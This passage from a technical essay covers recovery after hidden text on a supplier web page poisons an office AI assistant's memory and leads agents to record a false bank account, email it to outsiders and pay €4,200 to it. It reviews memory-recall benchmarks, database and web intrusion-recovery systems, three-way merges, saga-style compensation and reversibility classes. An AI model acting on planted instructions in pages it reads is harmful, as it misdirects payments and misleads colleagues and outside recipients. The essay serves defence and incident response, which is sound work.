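ER (eradication) measures how well a procedure removes planted entries, UR (utility retention) how well it keeps useful ones, and RR (re-emergence resistance) how well it stops the poison from coming back. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, the same formula that F1 uses for precision and recall. For example, a procedure with an ER of 0.9 and a UR of 0.6 has a harmonic mean of 0.72. If its RR is 0.5, its final score is 0.36.

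Only the instructions mixed with true facts in trusted records could not be removed automatically without destroying the rest of the store. For example, a colleague's genuine contact sheet for the supplier might contain one extra line about the new account. Deletion by source would not remove that line because the sheet's source is trusted, and deleting the whole sheet would lose the correct phone number that the company needs to check the account.

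"Taint and recall" suggests cutting out only the offending passage but does not test this. It might work on the contact sheet, where the extra line is separate from the rest. It would be riskier for a summary, where the same claim may have shaped several sentences. The same person designed the recovery tool and the benchmark, and the benchmark is small, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact scores.

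### Checking a finished recall

An agent's report that it has deleted something is poor evidence. *MemSecBench* gives no credit for such a report, or even for the delete command. It compares the contents of the memory before and after the repair, and passes the repair only if the malicious content is gone or neutralised and every required sound memory is still there. For the office assistant, a similar check would have four steps:

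1. Query every store directly, including caches, saved skills and other agents' memories. Search for the false number, for phrases such as "new bank details", and for the identifiers of the page and everything derived from it. Then repeat the agents' own searches with their normal settings, in case a revoked record still comes back.
2. Confirm that the sound material is still there, including W1 and the four true facts from W4.
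3. Start a new session and rerun the tasks that caused the harm. Ask for the supplier's account, request a weekly summary and have the second agent prepare an invoice payment, with simulated tools so that no money moves. Repeat each task several times with different wording.
4. Give the same tasks to a clean agent, with the same model and tools but a memory that the page never influenced. Compare the accounts, recipients and tool calls as well as the written answers.

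The rerun has to include the memory search, as it did in *MemPoison*, because the search can return another record in place of the deleted one, and that record might paraphrase it.

If the operator builds the clean agent's memory by copying the current memory and removing whatever the provenance graph marks as tainted, any tainted content the graph missed will be in both agents' memories, and the comparison will show no difference. A snapshot from before the assistant read the page avoids this problem but lacks sound notes written later, so a person has to read each difference and decide whether a missing note explains it. The clean agent also needs its own store, for the same reason that the reviewing agent in the revocation study did.

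A pass leaves room for an influence that appears only occasionally. If the false number appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If about 14% of runs are affected, there is still a 5% chance that 20 runs will all be clean. So 20 clean runs rule out only rates above 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and even that result applies only to the tasks and wording tested. For example, a test with a €4,200 invoice would miss an instruction to change the account on invoices over €10,000.

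The check can't cover a store that nobody knew about. For trained weights, the operator has only the behavioural tests in steps 3 and 4. An automatic judge also makes errors. The model that judged the results in *MemSecBench* agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 92% of 500 sampled records, so a person should read any result that a payment depends on.

The company should repeat the check after the agents have been running again for a week or two. A decision saved from W2 may not come up in the first test, and in the Graphiti experiment the unsafe rate was higher on the third of the later tasks than on the first.

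## Reverting files and databases that others have changed since

The supplier record (W5) and the shared document (W6) are in systems that people and other programs use all day. By the time an operator starts a recall, someone may have relied on the false account number, and someone else may have made a legitimate edit to the same record. Database researchers were working on both problems more than twenty years ago.

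### Bad transactions and the ones that read from them

A database groups changes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. It can easily cancel an unfinished transaction, but not one that has committed, or made its changes permanent. Jajodia, Ammann and Liu studied malicious transactions that had already committed in *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (2001), a report for the US Air Force. Restoring a backup from before the attack removes these transactions, but it also removes every good transaction since the backup, so more is lost the longer the attack goes unnoticed. The researchers instead developed ways to repair only the damaged part of the database, which they also described in a 2002 journal article.

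Their method depends on knowing what each transaction read. Felemban, Javed and colleagues (2018), in *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture*, give concise definitions. A transaction is malicious if it puts incorrect data into the database, whether because of an attack or a user's mistake. It is affected if it read data that a malicious or affected transaction wrote. In symbols, transaction j depends directly on an earlier transaction i if

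(write(i) − overwritten) ∩ read(j) ≠ ∅.

write(i) is the set of items i changed, read(j) is the set of items j read, and "overwritten" is the set of items other transactions replaced between i and j. The formula means that j read at least one item still holding the value i gave it.

Suppose the supplier's real account number is 1111 and W5 changed it to 2222. Before anyone noticed, a program scheduled next month's payment to the supplier and copied the account number into a payment order. A colleague then updated the supplier's phone number.

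| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| W5 | Nothing relevant | Account number | Malicious |
| Schedule the payment | Account number | Payment order | Affected |
| Update the phone number | Phone number | Phone number | Unaffected |

The operator undoes the bad work in reverse order, first deleting the payment order and then restoring the account number, 1111. The program schedules the payment again with the right number, and the new phone number stays. If someone had corrected the account number before the program ran, the program would have read the corrected number and the payment order would have been sound.

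The result also depends on how finely the database tracks reads. Felemban et al. track nothing smaller than a row. The account and phone numbers are in the same row, so row-level tracking would mark the phone update as affected too, and the colleague might have to enter it again.

The payment in W8 also relied on the false number, but deleting its entry from the company's ledger would make the books wrong, because the bank did send €4,200 to the wrong account.

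Databases at the time kept no record of which transaction had read which data. Jajodia and colleagues proposed either adding reads to the log or inferring them from templates of what each type of transaction normally reads. Templates suit a payroll program that runs the same queries every month, but they suit an agent much less well because a model may read different records each time. The host therefore has to log the agent's actual reads.

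An operator can sometimes reverse an attack without undoing the transactions it affected. In an example from Felemban and colleagues, an attacker adds 100 to one bank account and takes 200 from another, and two customers then withdraw money from those accounts. The bank can take back the 100 and return the 200 without touching the withdrawals, because addition and subtraction give the same total in any order. However, this would miss a withdrawal that the bank allowed only because of the inflated balance. Jajodia and colleagues generalised the idea by reordering the recorded history to put unaffected transactions before the malicious ones, then looking for affected transactions they could still save. They report that this saves more good work than following dependencies alone. It doesn't help with the payment order, because the copied 2222 has to be replaced with 1111 rather than adjusted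 by an amount.

The database also has to stay usable during the repair. In the bank example, the administrator shuts the whole system down for 2 minutes and 20 seconds, which locks out a customer whose account the attacker never touched. If the database stays open, new transactions can read bad data and spread the damage. Felemban and colleagues compromise by pausing transactions briefly while the system identifies what is damaged, then blocking only the affected part.

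### Replaying changes and running programs again

*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes software that recovers files after a break-in. Taser treats a program as tainted once it reads a tainted file, along with anything the program writes afterwards. To repair a file's contents, it takes a copy from before the attack and replays the recorded legitimate changes up to the first tainted one. It leaves untainted files alone, which makes the repair much faster than rebuilding the whole disk.

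Taser's strictest rules taint far too much, because many unrelated programs read the same shared files, such as login records. Taser therefore offers four looser policies that ignore some kinds of contact. The loosest ignores even reading a tainted file's contents. An administrator can also list files that should not spread taint. These options save more legitimate work but can miss the attacker's changes. They also create conflicts when a legitimate edit follows a tainted one in the same file. Taser then treats the later edit as dependent on the earlier one and leaves the file for a person to repair. The shared document in W6 would be such a case.

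Taser replays recorded changes but never reruns the program that made them, so it can't work out what a program would have written if it had read clean data. Retro can. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), describe its repair procedure:

1. Replace the attacker's action with one that does nothing.
2. Return the files it changed to an earlier saved version.
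3. Find the later actions that used those files, and compare each action's input before and after the repair.
4. Skip an action if its input is the same. Otherwise, run it again and repeat the process for anything that used its output.

The comparison in step 3 prevents a lot of unnecessary work. In the paper's example, an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to a computer's password file, and Alice later logs in. Alice's login reads that file, so Taser's strict rules would taint the login. Retro reruns only the lookup of Alice's own entry, gets the same answer as before, and leaves the rest of her session alone. Kim and colleagues report that Taser could wrongly roll back hundreds or thousands of files.

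Retro was tested on ten attack scenarios. Six needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a conflicting login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo some operations by hand. Recording enough detail for this made programs take 35% to 127% longer to run and added 4 to 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload.

*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) extends the method to web applications with a system called Warp. Recovery starts from a security patch. Warp reruns the requests that used the faulty code as if the patch had been in place before the attack. A request that gives the same result as before didn't exploit the fault and needs no further work. If the result differs, Warp rolls back the affected database rows and reruns any queries that might have read them. If a query now returns something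 different, Warp also reruns the page request that made it.

Warp also reruns what users did in their browsers. If Alice edited a wiki page that contained an attacker's code, Warp opens the repaired page in a copy of her browser and enters her edits again. This fails if the attacker created the page, because the repair removes it. Warp then queues the conflict and prompts her to resolve it when she next logs in. Warp recovered from all six attacks that Chandra and colleagues tried on the software that runs Wikipedia. It reduced the server's throughput by 24% to 27%.

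Retro and Warp would both correct the payment order. The scheduling program read the account number, which the repair changes, so the program runs again and copies 1111.

### Removing one request and keeping the rest

A busy web server handles many requests at once, so it can be hard to tell which one made a particular change. *ANCORA* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for attacks that start with a known malicious request. It marks the operating system's log with the request's identifier and follows every program the request started to find which files the request changed.

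Database changes are harder to match to a request because requests share a small pool of connections, but only one request uses a connection at a time. Ancora notes which connection the malicious request used and exactly when, then finds the statements sent over it during that time. To repair the database, it restores the last clean snapshot, removes the malicious statements from the log and runs all the others in their original order.

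Peng and colleagues tested Ancora on ten applications and 20 attack scenarios, with up to 150 simultaneous users, and report a recovery accuracy of 99.9%. They define it as

accuracy = requests recovered exactly / all requests,

where a request counts only if the set of restored operations has nothing missing and nothing extra. At 150 users, the average was 99.8% for database operations and 100% for files. Sanare, an earlier system that uses machine learning to guess which request made each change, scored 24% and 26%. In one detailed case, an attack made two database changes amid 5,398 database writes. Ancora removed just those two, while Sanare removed 13 legitimate changes as well.

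In the worst case, Ancora made responses 19.8% slower and reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 17.8%. It stored an average of 580 KiB per request, or roughly 550 GiB for every million requests. Recovery with 1,000 database operations took 9 seconds on average and 46 seconds in the slowest application.

The 99.9% measures how well Ancora matches operations to requests, not whether the legitimate requests had used the attacker's data. Peng and colleagues describe no step for finding those that had. If the scheduling program read the account number and then sent the database a statement containing "2222", Ancora would remove W5 but replay the false number into the payment order, and next month's payment could still go to the wrong account. The replay would correct the order only if the statement told the database to look up the supplier's current account.

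### Why an agent's steps don't repeat

These systems were designed for ordinary programs, which mostly do the same thing when given the same input. Where they don't, Warp records values such as the time or a random number and supplies them again during the repair. A host can likewise record a model call's output and reuse it, as long as the call's input hasn't changed.

But the repair changes the model's input. Once the operator removes the supplier's page, the recorded output no longer applies and the model has to answer again. The new answer may vary by chance, and each difference changes the input to later steps, which also have to run again. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this problem for programs that behave unpredictably. Warp still removes the attack's effects, but it may introduce unrelated changes and have to rerun more work.

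Retro's comparison of inputs is also much less useful for agents. Removing the page changes the context of every later model call in that conversation, so Retro would rerun them all, including the one that booked the room (W3).

Ancora treats everything that a malicious request did as malicious. That doesn't fit well here either, because an agent can make both sound and contaminated writes while handling one request from its user. The operator would have to separate individual tool calls instead. Warp needs a patch to start from, and no patch to the assistant's code would make it reliably ignore the hidden text.

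The older methods are still useful for the parts of an agent system that are ordinary software. The program that schedules payments can safely run again once the account number is corrected, as long as it only prepares the order and doesn't send it. To repair W5 and W6, the operator only needs to restore the old account number and remove the false paragraph, which doesn't require rerunning the assistant or using any other model.

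### When somebody else has changed the same file

In W6, the paragraph is harder to remove because a colleague has since edited another part of the document. The colleague is a later writer, meaning a person or program that changed the same file or record after the contaminated write. The operator has three ways to deal with the colleague's edits.

Restoring a snapshot replaces the whole file with the version from before the assistant's edit. A more cautious rule restores the old version only if nobody has changed the file since, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. A three-way merge tries to remove the assistant's edit and keep the colleague's. For W6, it would compare three versions of the document:

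- **Before:** the document without the false paragraph.
- **After:** the document just after the assistant added it.
- **Now:** the current document, with the colleague's edits.

Undoing the assistant's edit means going from "after" back to "before", which deletes one paragraph. The colleague's changes are the differences between "after" and "now". The merge applies both sets of changes if they are in different places and reports a conflict if they overlap.

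Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested these methods in *Can You Undo It?* as part of their work on rating how reversible agents' actions are. They tried each method in four situations, using four versions of a text file that differed only in their characters and line endings. This produced 48 observations, four in each cell of the table below, and the results within each cell always agreed.

| Situation | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
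|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Later edit on the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |
| No saved copy of the earlier version | Blocks the agent's edit beforehand | Blocks the agent's edit beforehand | Blocks the agent's edit beforehand |

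The merge was the only method that completed the recovery when somebody had edited another paragraph. The 48 observations are weak evidence of how often it would succeed in practice, because the four files were almost identical and 12 observations involved no recovery. Every later edit also happened after the agent had finished, so the tests don't cover two people saving at the same moment.

Leaving the file for a person to fix protects the later edit, but colleagues can still read the false account number. The operator should put a warning at the top of the document, or restrict access to it, until someone resolves the conflict.

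### Undoing changes in Git and a database

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo commands in Git, which programmers use to keep a history of their files, and in SQLite, a small database. They covered six tools in 16 situations, each with two sets of data. Repeating all the tests gave the same results.

In Git, a commit saves a set of changes as a new step in the history. The usual way to undo the latest commit is a soft reset, which moves the history back one step without altering the files. This worked for an ordinary commit but did not fully work when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. Before that commit, Git had kept markers showing that a merge was in progress, and the soft reset did not restore them. The files would look right, but the next commit would be an ordinary one, and the history would no longer show that the two lines of work had been merged.

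The undo failed in a worse way when a contributor had committed after the agent. Going back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so the work was recoverable. A check that stopped the undo unless the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this mistake.

The clearest case of data loss was in SQLite. The agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table. This returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, but it also deleted the new row.

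A different method worked well for changed values, and it suits W5. The tool that changed the database made each update permanent before it returned, so a later command to roll back had nothing to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value and wrote it back only if the agent's value was still there. For the supplier's record, with 7 as the supplier's identifier, the command would be:

```sql
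UPDATE suppliers
SET account = '1111'
WHERE id = 7 AND account = '2222';
```

The command changes only the account number, so the colleague's new phone number stays. If somebody has since entered 3333, the condition fails and the database reports that it changed no rows. The operator has to check for this, because the command finishes without an error and could easily be mistaken for a successful repair. In the tests, this method restored the old value when nobody had changed it again, preserved later edits to other rows, and kept a newer value when somebody had changed the same row.

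Checking and changing the record in one command also keeps the operator from overwriting a correction that a colleague makes between the two steps. Merging a file carries the same risk, so the operator should lock the document during the merge or check it again just before saving.

However, the condition doesn't check who entered the value. Suppose a colleague corrected the number to 1111, and another colleague changed it back to 2222 after reading the false paragraph in W6. The command would restore 1111, which is right here, but it would also hide that the false number had been entered twice. The record's change history would show both entries, so the operator would know to ask where the second colleague got the number.

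### An exact match with the past can be the wrong result

The SQLite and Git tests checked whether each undo restored the earlier state and whether it kept later work. An undo often did one but not the other.

| Agent's action | Later work | Undo | Earlier state returned | Later work kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a table | Somebody adds a row | Delete the table | Yes | No |
| Creates a table | Somebody adds a row | Check first, then stop | No | Yes |
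| Changes a value | Somebody changes another row | Write the old value back if the agent's is still there | No | Yes |
| Makes a Git commit | Somebody makes another commit | Go back one step | No | No |

An operator who judged each repair only by whether the database matched a backup would approve the undo that deleted the new row and reject the best repair in the table, which removed the agent's value and kept the other person's change.

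The operator should aim for the state that would exist if everyone else had done the same legitimate work and the assistant had never made the bad write. Kim and colleagues set the same goal for Retro. That state may never have existed. For the supplier's record, it combines the old account number with the new phone number, and no backup contains both. As with a memory repair, the operator should check that the false value is gone and that what ought to remain, here each later legitimate change, is still there.

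### Taking the false paragraph out of W6

The log holds the shared document's original text and the paragraph the assistant added, so the operator can reconstruct the versions before and after the edit. If the colleague has since changed the delivery dates two sections above, the merge deletes the false paragraph and keeps the new dates. The operator can confirm this by comparing the result with the current document. The only difference should be the missing paragraph.

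If the colleague corrected a spelling mistake inside the false paragraph, the merge reports a conflict. A person can resolve it quickly by deleting the paragraph, because the correction has no value without it. The decision is harder if the colleague added a true sentence there, such as the date of the next delivery, because that sentence should move elsewhere in the document.

A line-by-line merge could damage documents that aren't plain text. For these, Peng and colleagues show an administrator the last good version and a list of every later change, with the malicious ones marked. The administrator can then restore the old version, replay only the legitimate changes or repair the file by hand.

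A clean merge can still leave part of the damage. Suppose the colleague read the false paragraph and then wrote "Please use the new bank details from now on" in the introduction. The two edits are far apart, so the merge keeps that sentence and reports no conflict. Under the rule for database transactions, the colleague's edit would count as affected because the colleague had read the document while it contained the false paragraph. But undoing everything the colleague wrote after opening the document would also remove the delivery dates.

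The merge is too lenient here and the transaction rule is too strict, so the operator should run the merge and then review each later edit it kept. A search for the supplier's name and words such as "account" and "bank" will find the obvious cases. The colleague is the best person to ask about the rest.

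## Messages, payments and disclosures that cannot be taken back

The operator could repair the supplier record and the shared document without asking anyone outside the company. The email (W7) is in two other people's inboxes, and the €4,200 (W8) is in an account the company doesn't control. The operator can still act on both, but probably can't fully reverse either.

### What exact restoration requires

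Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring exactly what an agent changed. Somebody must have recorded the full earlier state, the operator must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log of the old value is therefore not enough, because it doesn't give the operator permission to restore that value or control over who has seen the new one.

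| Write | Earlier state recorded | Operator can write it back alone | Outsiders unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2, memory note | Yes, there was no note | Yes | Yes |
| W5, supplier record, before the payment | Yes, the old account number | Yes | Yes |
| W5, after the payment | Yes, the old account number | Yes | No, the bank has paid the wrong account |
| W7, email | Yes, there was no email | No, the copies are in other people's inboxes | No |
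| W8, payment | Yes, the old balance | No, a bank or the recipient has to return the money | No |

The two rows for W5 differ only in timing. For two days, restoring the old account number would have undone W5 completely. After the second agent paid the invoice, the same database command still corrected the record but did not recover the money.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi also sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by what it would take to undo a call that worked as requested. They labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

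| Class | What undoing takes | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Read rows from a database | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Commit changes in Git | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Create a database table, which can leave an empty internal table behind when deleted | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the changes a programmer has selected for the next Git commit | 39 |
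| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Run any command that changes a database | 115 |

The worst effect of a call determines its class. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the message later. The last example in the table, a general database command, starts at R4 because it can destroy data that nobody saved, even though an operator with the old account number can easily repair W5. A company can lower the class by saving the earlier state before each call, but this doesn't work for disclosures.

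Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are R4, but this doesn't show how often agents use them. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which were the hardest to agree on. Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1, the reviewer left one at R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. The reviewer kept 30 of the 34 tools drafted as R4. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise agreement from 51% to about 74%, or about 60% for the tools that change something. Independent reviewers might agree less often than these figures suggest, because this reviewer was a co-author who saw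 the AI's suggestions.

Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. If an edit to a shared document automatically sends a notification, Waghmare and Sufi class the edit by whether the document can be recovered, but a reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure will choose a higher class. This also affects W6, because removing the false paragraph doesn't remove a notification that quoted it.

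A tool's class can't be determined from its name alone either. In the researchers' browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor. Tools can also carry hints about whether they only read data, may destroy it or reach outside systems. When the researchers converted those hints into classes, the classes differed from the registry's for 118 of 481 tools. The conversion could not assign any tool to R2, the class for actions that a company can offset at a known cost.

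### Why a sent email gets two different labels

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes instead. They study users who change their minds while an agent is working, which raises the same question of what the agent can take back. If exec(a) is the effect of action a on the outside world, ∘ means "after", and id means no change, the classes are as follows:

- **Idempotent.** The action leaves the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file.
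- **Reversible.** There is an inverse action a⁻¹ for which exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id. Deleting a newly created file is an example.
- **Compensable.** There is no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible.** No compensation exists, or it costs too much. Their examples include a settled payment.

"Idempotent" is a confusing name here because it normally describes an action that has no further effect when repeated, which is also what their formula, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) = exec(a), means. Writing the false account number into the supplier record twice has the same result as writing it once. W5 would therefore satisfy the formula even though it changes the record, so the description in words is the one to use.

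Zhai and colleagues prove that undoing an unwanted compensable action always carries some penalty, and that an unwanted irreversible action prevents the agent from fully satisfying the user's new request. Even a more capable agent can't avoid either outcome. But the proof follows directly from the definitions, so it doesn't help an operator decide which class an action belongs to.

The two schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi class an email to outsiders as R4. Which is right depends on what the email contains. If it gives the wrong time for next week's meeting, a quick correction can leave everyone as well off as before, but a correction can't undo the disclosure of a password. W7 contains a false account number, so a correction can work until somebody uses the number.

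Zhai and colleagues also measure a task's reversibility as the share of the agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ = idempotent and reversible tools / all available tools.

They infer that at least a share 1 − ρ of the agent's actions will cause unavoidable harm if they conflict with the user's new request. That would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often. But an assistant with ten tools, one of which sends email, has a ρ of 0.9 whether it sends one email a month or a hundred a day.

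Their repair rule goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, starting again wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps as this rule did, with similar quality. The rule would work poorly for a recall, though, because the earliest such action in the assistant's log is the email. It would leave the false number in W2, W5 and W6, which are all reversible but came before the email. The operator still needs the provenance graph to find those.

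*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a sequence of actions from 0 to 1 by its least reversible step. An exact inverse can score 1, compensation scores less because something is lost, and an external side effect scores 0. This helps decide whether an agent should proceed. After an attack, however, the email alone could bring the score for all six derived writes to 0, even though the operator can repair four of them. Kang and colleagues also caution that finding a sequence of inverse actions doesn't prove that it will work.

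### Compensating in reverse order

The idea of compensation comes from databases. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) wanted to stop long transactions from tying up resources that shorter ones needed. A saga splits a long job into several transactions and allows other work to run between them. If they don't all finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the ones that did. The disadvantage is that other people can use each transaction's result before the saga has finished.

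Once other transactions depend on a payment or booking, undoing them all may be impractical. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz's *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* presents compensation as a way to undo a transaction without cancelling the ones it affected. A recall needs this option for payments and bookings, but it must still include a search for whatever depended on them.

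Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to teams of agents. Each action Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If action Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁,

starting with the most recent completed action. In their example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight.

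Reverse order matters when a later action depends on an earlier one. If an agent creates a folder and then puts a file in it, a tool that deletes only empty folders can't remove the folder until the file has gone. In symbols, if b came after a, then

(b ∘ a)⁻¹ = a⁻¹ ∘ b⁻¹,

which means undoing b before a. The algorithm that Zhai and colleagues give works from the oldest action forwards, so it is safe only if the order makes no difference.

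In a recall, reverse order would sensibly put the payment first, since the recipient may soon move the money, but it assumes that the agents have stopped. If the supplier record still contains the false number while the operator is calling the bank, the second agent could pay another invoice using it. The operator should therefore put a hold on payments to the supplier before starting any compensation.

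SagaLLM records which actions depend on which others and uses this to choose what to compensate, so it doesn't always have to cancel everything. It also saves booking references, cancellation rules and deadlines, because the agent that made a booking may no longer be available when someone needs to cancel it.

Chang and Geng describe compensation as a return to the original state, but their example includes cancellation fees. A traveller who pays them has no trip and less money than before. Their experiments used planning puzzles, such as getting friends to a wedding on time despite a traffic jam. Compensation in these puzzles meant changing the schedule, so the experiments didn't test refunds or cancellations.

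In one of those puzzles, when the traffic alert arrived at 1 pm, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport who had already reached it at 12:40. A model planning a recall could make the same kind of mistake and request a refund that the bank has already paid. The model should get the list of past actions from the log and should not be able to change that list.

### When a compensating step fails

A compensating action can also fail, and Chang and Geng give no procedure for handling that. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction*, a guide for software designers, recommends making each step safe to repeat and recording progress so that the system can resume from the step that failed. If only a person can fix the problem, the system should raise an alert with details of the failure. A step may also hang without reporting an error, so the system may need a time limit.

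Suppose the company asks its bank to recover the €4,200 and the connection drops before the bank replies. The company can't tell whether the request arrived. If it resends the request with the same reference number, a bank system designed for this can recognise the duplicate. Email has no such protection, so the operator should check the sent folder before resending a correction.

If the bank refuses, the company can still correct the email. Only steps that depend on the refund, such as closing the bank claim in the accounts, need to wait. Whether one step depends on another varies between businesses, which is partly why compensation is hard to standardise. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* found many competing approaches and no accepted standard theory.

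### Asking other services to repair themselves

The team behind Warp, the system that repairs web applications, later extended it to attacks that spread from one service to another. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, call the new system Aire. It gives every request and response between services an identifier, so that either side can refer to it later. A repair then works as follows:

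1. An administrator asks one service to cancel the bad request.
2. That service restores the affected data and reruns the requests that used it.
3. If a rerun changes something the service had sent to another service, it sends that service a repair request.
4. The other service checks that the sender has permission, then repairs itself in the same way.

In Aire, a repair request can delete or replace an earlier request, replace a response, or add a missing request. For example, if an administrator forgot to remove someone's access last month, Aire can add the removal at the right point in the history and rerun what followed.

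Chandra and colleagues decided against a central coordinator because independent services have no one they all trust with that much control. Also, if repair had to wait for every service to be online, an attacker could delay it by involving their own server and keeping it offline. With Aire, each service repairs itself as soon as it can and queues unsent repair requests. In the meantime, one service may have the repaired data while another still has the old data. Aire therefore makes each repair look like an ordinary change by another user, which most web services can already handle.

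In the main test, an attacker exploited a badly configured login service to join a question-and-answer site under someone else's name. The attacker posted code there, and the site automatically copied it to a code-sharing service. Aire removed the account, the post and the copy. It reran 105 of the question-and-answer site's 2,196 requests in 84 seconds. When the researchers kept the code-sharing service offline, the other two services still recovered, and Aire notified the administrator about the copy it couldn't remove.

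Even with all three services cooperating, Aire could not reverse everything. The site had already emailed users a daily summary containing the attacker's question, and somebody had downloaded the code. Aire sent the site's administrator a corrected summary and notified the person who had the code, but it could not recall the emails or clean that person's computer.

Aire depends on every affected service running it, keeping its logs and allowing the repair. In one test, an expired login token blocked a repair until the user logged in again. For W7, both recipients' email providers would have to let the company change messages in other people's inboxes. Providers have good reason to refuse, since a fraudster could use the same power to rewrite old invoices.

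The recipients may also have AI assistants that read W7 and saved the false number. Those assistants' memories are outside the company's provenance graph, so each recipient would need to run their own recall, starting from the company's email as the contaminated source.

### Leaked secrets and false information

A correction can undo much of the effect of a false claim, but not of a leaked secret. Suppose W7 had also contained the password to the company's account on the supplier's website. Changing the password would make the leaked one useless from then on, but it would not undo anything the recipients had already done with it. The operator would need to check the account's log for the time between the leak and the change, and treat anything an intruder could have seen in the account as leaked too.

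Some leaked information, such as a medical history, can't be replaced the way a password can. If an agent sends an employee's medical records to a stranger, the company can ask the stranger to delete them and perhaps get a written promise, but it can't easily check whether the stranger kept a copy.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that Aire cannot undo a leak, but they suggest a way to find one. An administrator would mark confidential data in advance. After a repair, Aire would list any request that returned this data originally but not when rerun without the attack. They did not build this. The list would be less reliable for agents because a model may look up different data on each run, but it could still give an operator possible leaks to investigate.

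Deleting a message is a weak remedy for either kind of information. It may remove the stored copy, but the recipient may already have read the message, seen a preview on a phone or forwarded it. A read receipt is good evidence that somebody opened an email, but a missing one proves little, so the operator should assume that W7 has been read. For a message on the company's own chat system, a complete access log might show that nobody opened it, in which case deletion could be enough.

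The hardest effects to trace are decisions. One recipient might buy from the same supplier and, after reading W7, pay a €10,000 invoice to the false account. A correction sent afterwards would protect only later payments. The other recipient might take the sudden change of bank details as a sign of trouble and choose a different supplier. The company's log ends with the sent email, so the company would learn of either decision only if someone mentioned it.

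Both recipients also have to believe the correction to W7. A second email about the supplier's bank details would look a lot like fraud, so the company should phone them. They only need to disregard the false account number and check with the supplier, so they do not have to accept the right number from the company.

### Getting the €4,200 back

How reversible W8 is depends on when somebody notices it. If the payment is still waiting in the company's own system, the company can cancel it. Once the bank has sent the money, the company needs the bank's help to get it back. After the money arrives, the recipient or the recipient's bank also has to agree to return it. An attacker is unlikely to agree and has good reason to empty the account quickly.

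A settled payment can sometimes be recovered. The Australian construction firm that paid a false invoice got most of its money back through its bank, so Zhai and colleagues' classification of settled payments as irreversible is too strong as a general rule. W8 is better described as R3 while the bank is still trying to recover the money, because the outcome depends on an outside process. If the attempt fails, the payment becomes R4.

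Recovering the money doesn't finish the repair, because the supplier still hasn't received its €4,200. The company has to pay the invoice again, this time to an account it has verified, and until any refund arrives it will have paid €8,400 for a €4,200 invoice. If the bank recovers €3,000 and charges a €50 fee, the company's loss is

4,200 − 3,000 + 50 = €1,250,

plus the staff time. The accounts should show both payments, the partial refund and the fee.

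Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. For W8, the log could help the company show its bank that the payment resulted from fraud rather than an ordinary dispute with the supplier.

### Whether most effects are reversible in practice

A fair objection is that businesses routinely reverse things, as when shops give refunds, hotels accept cancellations and companies restore files from backups. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, gives the example of a coffee shop that takes payment first and refunds it if it can't make the drink. The tool registry may also make agents' actions look more permanent than they are. Changing a database value counts as R4 by default, even though a saved copy of the old value is often enough to undo the change.

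The strength of this objection depends on what prevents a reversal. Some obstacles are technical, such as a missing backup or a tool with no undo command. Better software can remove many of these, and for W5 the software only had to save one account number.

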